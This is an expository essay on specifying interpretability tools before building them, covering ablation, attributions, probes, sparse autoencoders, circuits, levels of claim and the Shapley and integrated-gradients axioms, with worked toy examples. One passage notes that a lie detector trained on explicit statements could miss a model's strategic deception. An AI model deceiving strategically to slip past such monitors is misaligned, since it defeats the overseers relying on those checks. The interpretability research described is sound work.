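# Writing requirements for interpretability tools before building them

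## What interpretability tools report, and where the right report is unclear

Interpretability research tries to explain why neural networks behave as they do. A neural network turns a sentence, an image or a row of data into an output through layers of arithmetic. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the constants in that arithmetic, so a network's builders can measure what it does without knowing how it does it. Barez, Wu and colleagues call this the interpretability gap in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

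An interpretability tool is a procedure that takes a trained network and returns information about why it behaves as it does, such as a list of the words that influenced its output or a diagram of the parts that produced the behaviour. A requirement, which much of the literature calls a "desideratum", states, before anyone builds the tool, what it must output in a given case. Some requirements are easy to write because people agree on the correct report. For example, a word that the network ignores should get no credit. Others are hard because two people who both understand the network completely can still disagree about the correct report.

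### A small classifier, its activations and ablation

An invented classifier reads one sentence from a restaurant review and returns a score for how likely the sentence is to be a complaint. It has four units between the words and the score, and each unit computes one number. Units 1 and 2 are both 0.9 if the sentence contains a word of complaint, such as "cold", "rude" or "late", and 0 otherwise. Unit 3 is 0.7 if the sentence is in the past tense and 0 otherwise. Unit 4 is 0.5 if the sentence mentions food and 0 otherwise. The score is the larger of units 1 and 2, so units 3 and 4 have no effect on it.

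For the sentence "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude", the four units give 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and the score is 0.9. Those four numbers are the activations, the network's internal values for a particular sentence. A real language model has thousands of activations at every layer. Nobody knows in advance what they stand for, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

Ablation is the standard way to test whether an activation matters. The researcher replaces the activation with another value, runs the rest of the network, and checks how the output changes. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three common replacements. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the activation's average over a bank of other texts, and resampling uses the activation's value on another text, called the donor.

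The choice makes no difference for unit 3, since the score does not depend on that unit, but it makes a large difference for units 1 and 2 together. Zero ablation lowers the score from 0.9 to 0. If a third of the sentences in the bank contain a word of complaint, the average activation is 0.3, and mean ablation brings the score to 0.3. With resampling, the score falls to 0 if the donor sentence is harmless and stays at 0.9 if it is a complaint. So the question of what the classifier would do without these units has no answer until someone decides what replaces them. The untouched parts of the network also compute from the replaced values, so they operate under conditions unlike those in the intact network. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion.

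### Four kinds of tool

An attribution is a list of numbers, one per input, measuring how much each input contributed to an output. Here each input is a word; for an image it would be a pixel, and for a table a column. Any attribution needs a baseline to measure against, and a natural one here is a sentence with every word blanked out, which scores 0. The simplest attribution tool blanks one word at a time and records the drop in the score. "Soup" gets 0, which seems right. But "cold" and "rude" also get 0, because when either is blanked, the other still sets off units 1 and 2. A tool that divided up the whole drop from 0.9 to 0 would give "cold" and "rude" 0.45 each. Both tools measure how much each word contributes to the score, but not how the model computes the score from the words.

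A probe is a small classifier trained to read a concept, meaning a property that a person can name, from a network's activations. To build one for past tense, a researcher collects sentences, labels each as past tense or not, records the four activations for each sentence, and fits a simple model that predicts the label from the activations. On this network, the probe would learn to predict the label from unit 3 without making any mistakes, even though the network's score never uses unit 3. As Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a successful probe establishes that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

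To use a probe, researchers choose a concept and then look for where the network carries it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the opposite approach, which first takes the network apart and then asks what each piece is for. The best-known tool for the second approach is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It learns a large dictionary of directions, each a fixed pattern across the units, and rewrites any set of activations as a sum of only a few of them. A latent is one such direction together with its activation, meaning how much of the direction a given sentence contains. For the soup sentence, an SAE might find one latent that covers units 1 and 2 equally, one for unit 3 and one for unit 4. The SAE doesn't name its latents, so someone has to read the sentences that activate each one and guess at a label such as "complaint"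 or "food". A latent can also help to rebuild the activations even if the network itself doesn't compute with it.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out a given task. The usual check is to ablate everything outside the subset and see whether the behaviour remains. When the task is flagging complaints and we ablate with zeros, three subsets pass on every possible sentence: unit 1 with its connections, unit 2 with its connections, and the two together. A search for a circuit could return any of the three with a perfect score.

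### Redundancy, correlation and hierarchy

Two parts are redundant when either is enough for the result, as when a ceiling light and a reading lamp are each bright enough to read by. Units 1 and 2 are redundant in this way, and so are "cold" and "rude" in the soup sentence. An engineer who wants to disable the complaint flag needs a circuit that includes both units, since removing one leaves the flag working, but a student who wants the shortest correct account of how the classifier detects a complaint needs only unit 1. For a reviewer who asks which single word to soften, the right report gives both words a score of zero, because changing either one alone would not help. The restaurant's manager, who asks why the sentence got its score, will want both words to receive credit. The Shapley axioms, a set of conditions from game theory, also lead to an even split here.

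Two inputs or concepts are correlated when they tend to occur together. Suppose that in the restaurant's reviews the word "waiter" appears mostly in sentences that also contain "rude", but the classifier does not use "waiter". An analyst who wants to know what the classifier computes will want the tool to give "waiter" zero credit. Another analyst, who sees only fragments of reviews and wants to know what each visible word indicates about the score, will want "waiter" to get some credit, because sentences that contain it score higher on average. Correlated concepts pose a harder problem. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of data in which sentiment and topic always change together. What a method recovers from such data need not correspond to either one separately.

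People confuse redundancy in a model with correlation in its data because both leave two candidates for the same credit. If the same classifier were run on reviews from another restaurant, where polite and rude waiters appear equally often, the correlation between "waiter" and "rude" would weaken or disappear, but units 1 and 2 would remain as redundant as before. Deleting unit 2 and keeping the original reviews would remove the redundancy but leave the correlation. Testing on sentences that contain only one of the two words separates the effects of the correlated words, but detecting redundant units requires intervening on the network, and ablating one unit at a time won't reveal them.

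Two concepts form a hierarchy when every case of one, the child, is also a case of the other, the parent. In the reviews, every sentence that mentions soup also mentions food. It is unclear whether a tool that lists the concepts active in a soup sentence should list only "soup" or both "soup" and "food". Someone counting how often customers write about food needs the parent to appear every time, but someone who wants a brief description of one sentence will find "food" superfluous next to "soup". An SAE may omit "food" regardless of what the user needs. Its "food" latent can stay at zero on soup sentences because the "soup" latent already includes the "food" direction, an effect known as absorption.

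Disagreements like these arise because people use the report for different purposes, and knowing more about the network will not resolve them. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant will act on the list of factors, so a false entry does harm, and the list should be short. The scientist can use expert knowledge to weed out false entries and would rather read a long list than miss something.

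### Why the choice is better made early

According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, sound evaluation needs clearly defined criteria for a good explanation. In practice, researchers often leave the target implicit. Joshi and colleagues quote typical questions, such as "What does this head do?", that seem precise but don't specify what quantity would count as an answer.

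Without a stated target, developers use proxies that they can measure. For SAEs, these include the reconstruction error (the gap between the original and rebuilt activations) and the number of latents active at once. Barez and colleagues caution that improving these measures does not reliably make an SAE better at the tasks people want it for. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, add that an SAE can score well while splitting one property across several latents. Circuits have the same problem. Geng and colleagues show that the usual score can be higher for the worse of two equal-sized circuits. A better search procedure would not fix this, because it would still optimize the same score.

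The training objective of a tool also settles the ambiguous cases, usually without anyone noticing. In its standard form, training an SAE means making the average of this quantity small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here h stands for the activations, ĥ for the rebuilt activations, z for the list of latent activations, ‖z‖₁ for the sum of their absolute values, and λ for the weight on the sparsity penalty. Each direction in the dictionary has length one. Suppose that in the training reviews, the sentences in the past tense are exactly the ones that mention food. Units 3 and 4 are then either 0.7 and 0.5 or both 0. A dictionary with a separate latent for each unit rebuilds these values exactly, with ‖z‖₁ = 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 when the units are active. A dictionary with one latent that points along both also rebuilds them exactly, with ‖z‖₁ = √(0.7² + 0.5²), or about 0.86. The merged latent has a lower sparsity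 penalty, so training will tend towards it.

Nobody decided that tense and food should count as one concept. The merged latent may be acceptable to someone who only wants a compact summary of those reviews, but it misleads anyone who later uses it to interpret "The soup is cold", which is in the present tense but activates a latent that also stands for the past tense. If the tool's designers had first written a requirement that the two concepts get separate latents whenever the network has separate units for them, they would have seen the conflict with the objective before training.

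Committing early also leaves researchers less room to pick a purpose that suits the explanation they favour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which treats explanations as statistical estimates, holds that a network has no single correct explanation until someone fixes the purpose, after which the best explanation is an objective matter. The paper acknowledges that researchers can still pick a purpose to suit a favoured explanation, and asks only that they make the choice public. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses. That exemption is sensible, because a researcher who does not yet know which concepts a network uses can hardly write down in advance how a tool should treat them.

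### Words with several meanings

A requirement can't be clear if its terms aren't, and interpretability papers use terms inconsistently. Subhash and colleagues found papers that use one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. Three words are especially confusing.

"Feature" can mean a word or pixel fed into the model. Joshi and colleagues use it for any subspace of the model's internal representations, interpretable or not. Shi and colleagues use it for a property of the data, such as "is written in French", to which the network assigns a direction. Many papers on SAEs use it for what the table below calls a latent.

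"Completeness" means different things for attributions and circuits, and neither kind implies the other. Attributions of 0.45 for "cold" and 0.45 for "rude" are complete because they add up to the whole score of 0.9. A circuit with units 1 and 2 is complete because it leaves out no backup.

"Faithfulness" is the least consistently defined of these terms. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, observes that researchers often define it ad hoc and use it for two separate goals: finding the parts that help a model do a task, and finding every part that affects the task, including those that hurt performance. *MIB* starts from a ratio, where 1 means the circuit fully matches the model on the chosen measure and 0 means it recovers nothing. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), faithfulness is a distance, so 0 is the best possible result. The word is also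 used in research on chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) concludes that in this research the word refers to a family of related quantities, one of which is only whether the written reasoning mentions a hint.

The table gives each word a single meaning, which applies from here on. An axiom is a requirement stated mathematically and meant to hold for every model the tool is used on. "Concept" is narrower here than in Barez and colleagues, who allow for concepts that no human language has a word for. The table excludes these because nobody can write a requirement about a concept they cannot name.

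| Word | Meaning from here on | Usage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One coordinate of what the model receives: a word, a pixel, a column of a table | Often "feature" |
| Concept | A property of what the model receives that a person can name, such as past tense | Sometimes "feature" |
| Latent | One learned direction of an SAE, together with its activation | Often "feature" |
| Efficiency | The axiom that attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output | Sometimes "completeness" |
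| Circuit completeness | The requirement that a circuit include every part that does the job, backups included | Usually just "completeness" |
| Dummy | The axiom that an input the model never uses gets zero | Sometimes "sensitivity", which can also mean how much an explanation shifts when the inputs change slightly |
| Faithfulness | Agreement between an explanation and what the model computes, with the measure stated at each use | Ratios, distances and keyword checks, with high or low as the better score |

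## Deciding what question the tool must answer

Before writing a requirement, a team has to know who will read the tool's report, what that person will decide with it, and what the report has to explain. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026), a study of how software teams write requirements for explanations, adds the context, the form, the level of detail and the criteria for accepting the result. Leaving these out makes it hard to check whether the explanation is good enough, but specifying too much may make the requirement infeasible or rule out good designs.

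### The object of the explanation

Someone who asks why the complaint classifier flagged a review may want any of four things explained. The first is the function, meaning how scores depend on sentences, regardless of what happens in between. The second is the mechanism, meaning the units and connections that compute the scores. The third is the training procedure that produced those units, and the fourth is the data, meaning patterns in the reviews themselves.

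Choosing whether to explain the function or the mechanism settles some ambiguous cases. Deleting unit 2, the backup, leaves every score unchanged, so an explanation of the function can leave it out. An explanation of the mechanism needs to mention it, because otherwise readers would wrongly predict the effect of removing unit 1.

In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) distinguish explanations of how a model uses the current input from explanations that also cover how training produced the model. In their example, a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A map of the influential pixels helps to diagnose that error, but an account of how training led to it may suggest where else the system will make the same mistake. They also say a plausible story made up after the fact can be enough for a user puzzled by a service robot's route, but an accident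 investigator needs the actual reason. In *Interpretability requirements*, which gives guidance for safety-critical systems, Rhys Ward adds that developers mostly need a model's overall logic, while end users need explanations of individual decisions.

People easily confuse questions about the model with questions about the data. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Understanding patterns in data was a goal for 58.8% of them, and 70.6% used attribution, so at least ten people reported both. An attribution describes what a model does with its inputs, so it supports a conclusion about the data only if the model learned the pattern in question rather than a proxy for it.

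### How the decision fixes the requirement

Subhash and colleagues require a list with no false positives for both the loan applicant and a heart patient who wants to lower a predicted risk. If either person changes a feature on the list, the model's output should change.

Even this requirement needs careful wording. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone with an income below £30,000 or debts above £10,000, and an applicant fails both tests. If the tool must list only factors that would each reverse the refusal on their own, its list will be empty. It should instead list the fewest factors that would reverse the refusal if all of them changed together. Here those are income and debt, which is what the applicant needs to know. The requirement should also restrict the list to things the applicant can change. As Moshkovitz and colleagues point out, an explanation can be perfectly faithful to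 the model's decision boundary and still be useless because it involves changing the person's age.

A requirement for the heart patient's use must also call for evidence about what causes heart disease, because evidence about the model alone can't show whether a change would improve the patient's health. Suppose the model treats a heart drug as a sign of risk because sick people take it. Stopping the drug would lower the predicted risk, so the drug is not a false positive in the sense above, but the patient may get worse.

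For a reviewer who vets a risk predictor for a hospital or a court, as for the protein scientist, omissions matter more than length. According to Subhash and colleagues, this reviewer needs a more complete explanation of the whole model. One measure of omissions in their survey keeps only the highest-ranked inputs, sets the rest to the baseline, and takes the difference in output:

insufficiency = |f(x) − f(x_kept)|

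Here f is the model, x is the full input and x_kept is the input with only the highest-ranked words left. For "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude", keeping only "cold" still gives a score of 0.9, so the insufficiency is 0, the best possible value, even though the list leaves out the redundant word "rude". If the reviewer wants to know about every sufficient cause, the requirement has to include that, because this measure will not detect the omission.

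### From broad aims to a stated use

Developers rarely work back from a decision like this. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, found that researchers optimize narrow technical objectives while claiming broad and often vague uses, such as "debugging" or "trust". Chen and colleagues prefer to treat the tools as diagnostics. An X-ray can reveal a broken bone and a heart monitor can reveal an irregular rhythm, but neither lets a doctor understand a patient's overall health.

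In the workflow they propose, researchers and users first agree on a target use case, then select methods that might serve it, and finally test those methods on it. Before selecting a method, the team should check that simpler diagnostics don't already solve the problem. In their running example, a data scientist wants to debug a model that detects objects in images. Discussion narrows this goal to finding out whether the model relies on objects that appear alongside the target, and then whether it treats a person as a sign of a tennis racket. The last question leads almost directly to a requirement. On images that show a person and no racket, the tool must report whether the person raised the score for "racket". The general goal of debugging doesn't yield a comparable requirement. Good mathematical properties can't replace a stated use either, because attributions that satisfy efficiency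 and a second axiom, linearity, can do no better than guessing on some questions about a model's behaviour.

The gap remained several years later. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% proposed new methods, while 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve and 11% included a user study. These percentages are rough, because the model's answers were checked on a sample of only 25 and matched the researchers' answers 88% of the time, but errors at that rate would not explain the difference between 77% and 11%. Moshkovitz and colleagues want papers to state a precise objective, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness against that objective, describe a real application, and evaluate the method with its intended users.

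Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a more practical standard. They call interpretability work actionable if it informs decisions outside interpretability research that people would not otherwise have made. They grade it by how precisely it specifies the action and how well evidence supports the action's value. Their checklist for researchers has six points:

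1. Define a clear goal, meaning a specific problem that the work should eventually help to solve.
2. Identify the audience, since developers, practitioners and policymakers need different reports.
3. Propose concrete actions that the findings make possible.
4. Validate the proposal empirically, where possible by carrying out the action and measuring its effects.
5. Evaluate in realistic settings, including large models and data from outside the laboratory.
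6. Judge success by what the findings enable. They should beat standard baselines such as prompting, hold up across models and settings, leave unrelated abilities intact, and give the audience explanations it can use.

A specification can set out the goal, the audience, the action and the baseline before anyone builds the tool. Developers have reason to avoid specifying the baseline, because another interpretability method is easier to beat than a well-written prompt.

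Some aims can't be requirements on a tool. In *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*, Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026) sort desiderata by whether they constrain the AI system, the explanation method, the explanation itself, the person or the institution. Accountability, for example, depends on an organization's procedures, which no explanation method can supply. Zhang and colleagues then draw a graph with arrows from each prerequisite to whatever depends on it. For every item, they ask whether it has a clear definition, a formal statement, an algorithm and a metric, and turn the gaps into research tasks.

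When they apply this to human oversight, they start from the overseer's responsibility and the system's performance and work backwards to the prerequisites. Some of these, such as faithfulness, already have usable tests, while others, such as understandability, lack a precise definition. They also find that techniques for different desiderata may conflict, since many rely on attributions while concept-based methods suit actionability better. They acknowledge that the graphs reflect their judgement and that others might draw them differently. Even so, the exercise makes a team look for properties that a tool could have, instead of writing "the tool must make the system accountable".

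### Six levels of claim

A specification can name the user and the decision and still be unclear about how strong a claim the tool must support. "Find where the network represents past tense" might mean that some classifier can predict tense from the activations, or that the network uses tense to compute its output. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim, which apply here to concepts and the directions that represent them.

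| Level | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations carry statistical information about the concept | A decoder that predicts the concept better than a stated predictor with no access to the activations |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder can read the concept's value accurately | An R² of at least 1 − ε for that kind of decoder, where ε is a stated tolerance |
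| 3. Identification | The tool has recovered the network's own directions, apart from their order, sign and scale | A comparison with known directions, or a proof of recovery whose assumptions hold for this network |
| 4. Functional substitution | The tool's reconstruction can replace the activations | A run of the network on the reconstruction that preserves its behaviour |
| 5. Causal deployment | The concept affects behaviour through the claimed pathway | An intervention on the concept, such as ablation, that changes behaviour through that pathway |
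| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account describes how the network computes | Correct predictions about interventions, both inside the network and in its output, that played no part in fitting the account |

The score at level 2 is R² = 1 − E[(f − f̂)²] / Var(f), where f is the concept's true value, f̂ is the decoder's estimate, E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always outputs the average of f scores 0.

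In the complaint classifier, past tense passes at level 2 but fails at level 5 because the score ignores unit 3. Real networks can also contain readable information that they don't use much. Shi and colleagues describe experiments on single neurons that detect French text. Ablating one such neuron raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

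A tool can meet a higher level and fail a lower one. In the earlier example, past tense and food always occur together in the reviews, so an SAE learns one merged latent for both. On those reviews, the merged latent predicts tense perfectly (level 2) and rebuilds units 3 and 4 exactly, so substituting the reconstruction leaves the scores unchanged (level 4). The latent fails at level 3 because its direction lies between the two units. Substitution is a weak test here, because a reconstruction that sets units 2, 3 and 4 to zero also preserves every score.

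To see what level 6 adds, suppose someone claims that the score is the average of units 1 and 2. This formula matches the network's score for every sentence, and it correctly predicts that zeroing both units brings the score to 0. But if we zero only unit 1, the formula gives 0.45 for a complaint, while the network still returns 0.9. An ablation can therefore support a causal claim without ruling out a false account of the computation.

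Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about refusal, which is when a language model declines a harmful request. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, researchers can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer. If editing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can claim that the edit has this effect under the tested conditions. These results don't yet justify claiming that researchers have found the refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal).

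A specification should therefore state the level its intended use requires. A monitor that only has to detect a topic needs only level 2. The engineer who wants to disable the complaint flag needs level 5, and could write: "The tool must list units whose joint zero ablation brings the score to 0 on every complaint, with no unnecessary units." A correct tool would then report units 1 and 2. An auditor who has to predict how a network will behave after untested changes needs level 6.

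### The case against writing requirements early

A requirement may assume a false theory of how networks represent things. For example, "Give each concept its own latent" fits the strong feature hypothesis, which says that a network's whole computation breaks down into directions that each have a meaning people can understand in isolation. There is good evidence that networks represent many concepts as directions, but much less that they represent everything this way.

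A network might, for example, count how often it has repeated an internal step. The count corresponds to nothing in the input or output, and only someone who understands the procedure could interpret it. A tool that correctly found this count would fail a requirement that every latent have a plain label. A tool could also meet that requirement with a poor description. If a network represents five dishes and four kinds of complaint separately, nine directions are enough, but a large dictionary might learn 20 latents, one for each combination of dish and complaint. All 20 would have clear labels but would hide the simpler structure.

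Some knowledge may not be stored as a direction. A chess program that chooses a move by searching through thousands of positions need not store the reason for its choice in any one place. When researchers do find a structure, it may not be a single direction. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange days, months and years in circles, each within a two-dimensional space, although correlated one-dimensional features could also produce a circle.

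Another objection is that research needs room to explore. David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) responds to a call for "pragmatic interpretability" from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. As Orgad and colleagues summarize his argument, nobody can yet predict which techniques will produce useful insights, so researchers should be free to follow their curiosity. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider and reject a related argument, that deep learning itself advanced through methods that came before any theory. They answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions measurably improved, and that explainability has none. Their answer supports early requirements that fix what counts as a correct answer but leave researchers free to choose the method, as image-recognition benchmarks did.

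Requirements for interpretability can leave the same freedom. The engineer's requirement refers only to units and scores, so it would still apply if the strong feature hypothesis proved false. A requirement about concepts may depend on an assumption about representation, but its author can write the assumption next to it and withdraw both if the assumption proves false. An SAE's training objective already contains that assumption, whether or not anyone writes the requirement down.

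Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* contains the most useful case history, with evidence both for and against writing requirements first. DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by reconstruction error and sparsity. The team says that in the first six months it learned little about whether SAEs could give an interpretable representation of any activation. It learned far more from proxy tasks, which are objective tests that stand in for the real goal. For instance, it had predicted that probes built on SAE latents would generalize better to unfamiliar data, and they mostly did not. Requirements tied to a use would have exposed this sooner. But SAEs also proved good at discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signs of whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. A specification limited to known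 uses could have missed that value.

As a compromise, the team limits open-ended exploration to a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looks for a proxy task that can validate the findings. If there is none, they move on. They also warn that a proxy can become a bad target. A lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" would do well on a test made of such statements but miss strategic deception. The team therefore keeps checking whether success on the task still reflects progress toward the real goal.

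Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. Orgad and colleagues do not ask that all research be actionable immediately, and Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods that claim to help users, not research into model internals for its own sake. Bau's objection still counts against a two-week limit, since a technique whose use becomes clear only years later would fail it. It counts much less against requirements for a tool that someone is about to rely on, because that person already has a decision to make.

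## Axioms for attribution methods: Shapley values and integrated gradients

Researchers have stated requirements for attribution methods more formally than for most other interpretability tools, partly because attributions are hard to check afterwards. Suppose a tool ranks the pixels of an image by importance, a researcher scrambles the top-ranked ones, and the model's score drops sharply. The ranking may be right, or the model may have failed because the scrambled image is unlike anything in its training data. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) report that they could think of no empirical test that separated errors in the attribution method from errors in the model or artefacts of altering the image. They therefore started from axioms, most of them from the part of economics that studies how to share a joint cost or payout.

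### Shapley's four axioms

Lloyd Shapley gave the best-known answer to the sharing problem in 1953. In his paper, now online as *A value for n-person games* (2009), he set out to value the prospect of having to play a game. A game here consists of a set N of players and a rule v that gives the amount each coalition S of players can earn together. The Shapley value assigns each player i a number, φᵢ(v).

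For attribution, researchers treat the inputs as players. The value function v(S) defines the model's output when only the inputs in S are available. The simplest rule keeps the inputs in S and sets the others to the baseline, so v(N) is the model's actual output and v(∅) is the baseline output. The table gives the four axioms that *Advances in Value Theory* lists as standard, with the efficiency axiom adjusted for cases where v(∅) is not zero.

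| Axiom | In symbols | For players sharing a payout | For inputs to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Σᵢ φᵢ(v) = v(N) − v(∅) | The shares use up the whole payout | The attributions add up to the output minus the baseline output |
| Symmetry | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v) | Players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share | Inputs that have the same effect in every combination get the same attribution |
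| Dummy | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0 | A player who never adds anything gets nothing | An input that never changes v gets zero |
| Additivity | φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w) | A player's share of two separate jobs is the sum of the shares for each | An input's attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of its attributions for each |

Shapley himself used three axioms. His efficiency axiom, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, gave the members of a coalition T all of v(T) whenever the players outside T never add anything. The dummy axiom follows from this, because adding a player who never adds anything to T leaves v(T) unchanged, so that player's share must be zero.

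Not all the reasons for the axioms carry over from players to inputs. Efficiency needs a different justification for models, because players can't share out more money than they earned, but a tool can report attributions that total more than the output. Symmetry is justified by fairness among players, while for inputs it only stops the tool from favouring one column of a table over another that does the same thing. The dummy axiom carries over easily, since few people would want to credit an input that has no effect. Additivity is useful for models that average the predictions of smaller models, such as a forest of decision trees, because it makes the attributions for the forest the average of those for its trees.

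### The formula and a worked example

Suppose an insurer's model computes a surcharge, in hundreds of pounds, as

f = 2a + ab

Here a is 1 if the driver is under 25, b is 1 if the car is powerful, and c is 1 if the car is red. Each is otherwise 0. The model ignores c. A customer for whom all three are 1 pays 3, or £300. The baseline is a customer for whom all three are 0, who pays nothing.

With only a available, v(a) = 2. With only b, v(b) = 0, because a powerful car costs an older driver nothing extra. With both, v(ab) = 3, and adding c to any of these sets changes nothing. So £200 of the surcharge is due to age alone, and the remaining £100 arises only when a young driver has a powerful car. The axioms have to settle who gets credit for that £100. Their answer, for n inputs, is

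φᵢ(v) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the probability that, when inputs arrive one at a time in a random order, exactly those in S arrive before i. The formula therefore gives the average change in v when i arrives. If a arrives before b, it adds 2 and b then adds 1. If b arrives before a, it adds 0 and a then adds 3. Both orders are equally likely, so a gets 2.5, b gets 0.5 and c gets 0. These add up to 3, as efficiency requires.

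### Why the axioms allow only one answer

The proof starts from very simple games. Each has a set of players T and is worth a fixed amount if every member of T is present and zero otherwise. The dummy axiom gives zero to everyone outside T. Symmetry gives the members equal shares, and efficiency makes those shares add up to the fixed amount, so the axioms allow only one division.

Any value function with v(∅) = 0 is a sum of such games, in exactly one way. We find the amounts by starting with single inputs and working up to larger sets. The amount for T is v(T) minus the amounts already found for the smaller sets inside T. In the insurance model, this gives 2 for a alone, 0 for b alone, and 3 − 2 − 0 = 1 for a and b together. Every other set gets 0. By additivity, the attributions for v are the sums of those for the simple games, so a gets 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and b gets 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. *Local Additive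 Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sketches the argument for any number of inputs. To complete the proof, we also need to check that the formula satisfies all four axioms.

Dropping any one axiom allows other rules. Each rule in the next table satisfies three of the axioms and violates the fourth, and each gives a different answer for the same customer.

| Axiom dropped | A rule that satisfies the other three | a | b | c |
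|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Reset one input at a time and record the drop in output | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Symmetry | Always add the inputs in the order a, b, c | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Dummy | Split the total equally among all inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Additivity | Split the total equally among the inputs that ever change v | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, whose 2017 method SHAP made Shapley values popular in machine learning, claimed that three axioms determine the Shapley value without the symmetry axiom. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) refuted this with a rule that always adds inputs in the same order. The rule satisfies the three axioms but can assign different credit from the Shapley value. For a model that multiplies three inputs, all equal to 1, it gives the last input all the credit, while the Shapley value gives each input a third.

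### Integrated gradients

The Shapley formula switches each input from its baseline value to its actual value in one step. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, changes all inputs together and gradually. It follows the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and accumulates the effect of each coordinate on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

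The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when only input i changes, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the insurance example, the line passes through points where a, b and c all equal α. The gradient for a is 2 + b, so a gets the integral of 2 + α, which is 2.5. The gradient for b is a, so b gets the integral of α, which is 0.5. The gradient for c is 0, so c gets 0. These attributions equal the Shapley values for this model.

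Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method with these axioms:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one coordinate and the outputs differ, that coordinate gets a nonzero attribution.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- Dummy and efficiency: as in Shapley's list, but stated for the function f itself.
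- Linearity: the attributions for αf + βg are α times those for f plus β times those for g, for any constants α and β.
- Symmetry: if swapping two inputs never changes the function, and the two have equal values in x and equal values in x′, they get equal attributions.

The sensitivity axiom rules out attribution methods that use only the gradient at the input. For example, a function of one input might rise from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stay flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, so a method that uses only that gradient gives the input no credit, even though the input raised the output. Integrated gradients also includes the gradients where the function was rising, so it gives the input the full credit of 1.

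Implementation invariance requires the tool to explain the function rather than the mechanism. The words in a review must get the same attributions whether or not the complaint classifier has its backup, unit 2. Some popular methods break this axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a version of SHAP for deep networks that applies the Shapley value layer by layer. For the product of three inputs, all equal to 1 with baseline 0, the inputs get attributions of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂. They get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it first multiplies x₂ by x₃. The attribution to x₁ differs between the two networks even though they compute the same function.

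Integrated gradients derives from *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (Aumann and Shapley, 1968), which extended the Shapley value to games with a continuum of players. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the connection by dividing each input's change into many small steps and treating each step as a player. If the function is smooth, the Shapley value of this game approaches integrated gradients as the steps shrink.

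When inputs can only be 0 or 1, integrated gradients can give different attributions for two models that agree on every possible input, because its gradual path passes through fractional values, such as a = 0.5, where the models can differ. For example, replacing the insurance model with 2a + a²b doesn't change what any possible customer is charged. The Shapley values stay at 2.5 and 0.5, but integrated gradients now gives about 2.67 and 0.33. Implementation invariance allows this, since the formulas are different functions once fractions count as inputs. An insurer who wants attributions to depend only on what customers would pay has to add that as a separate requirement.

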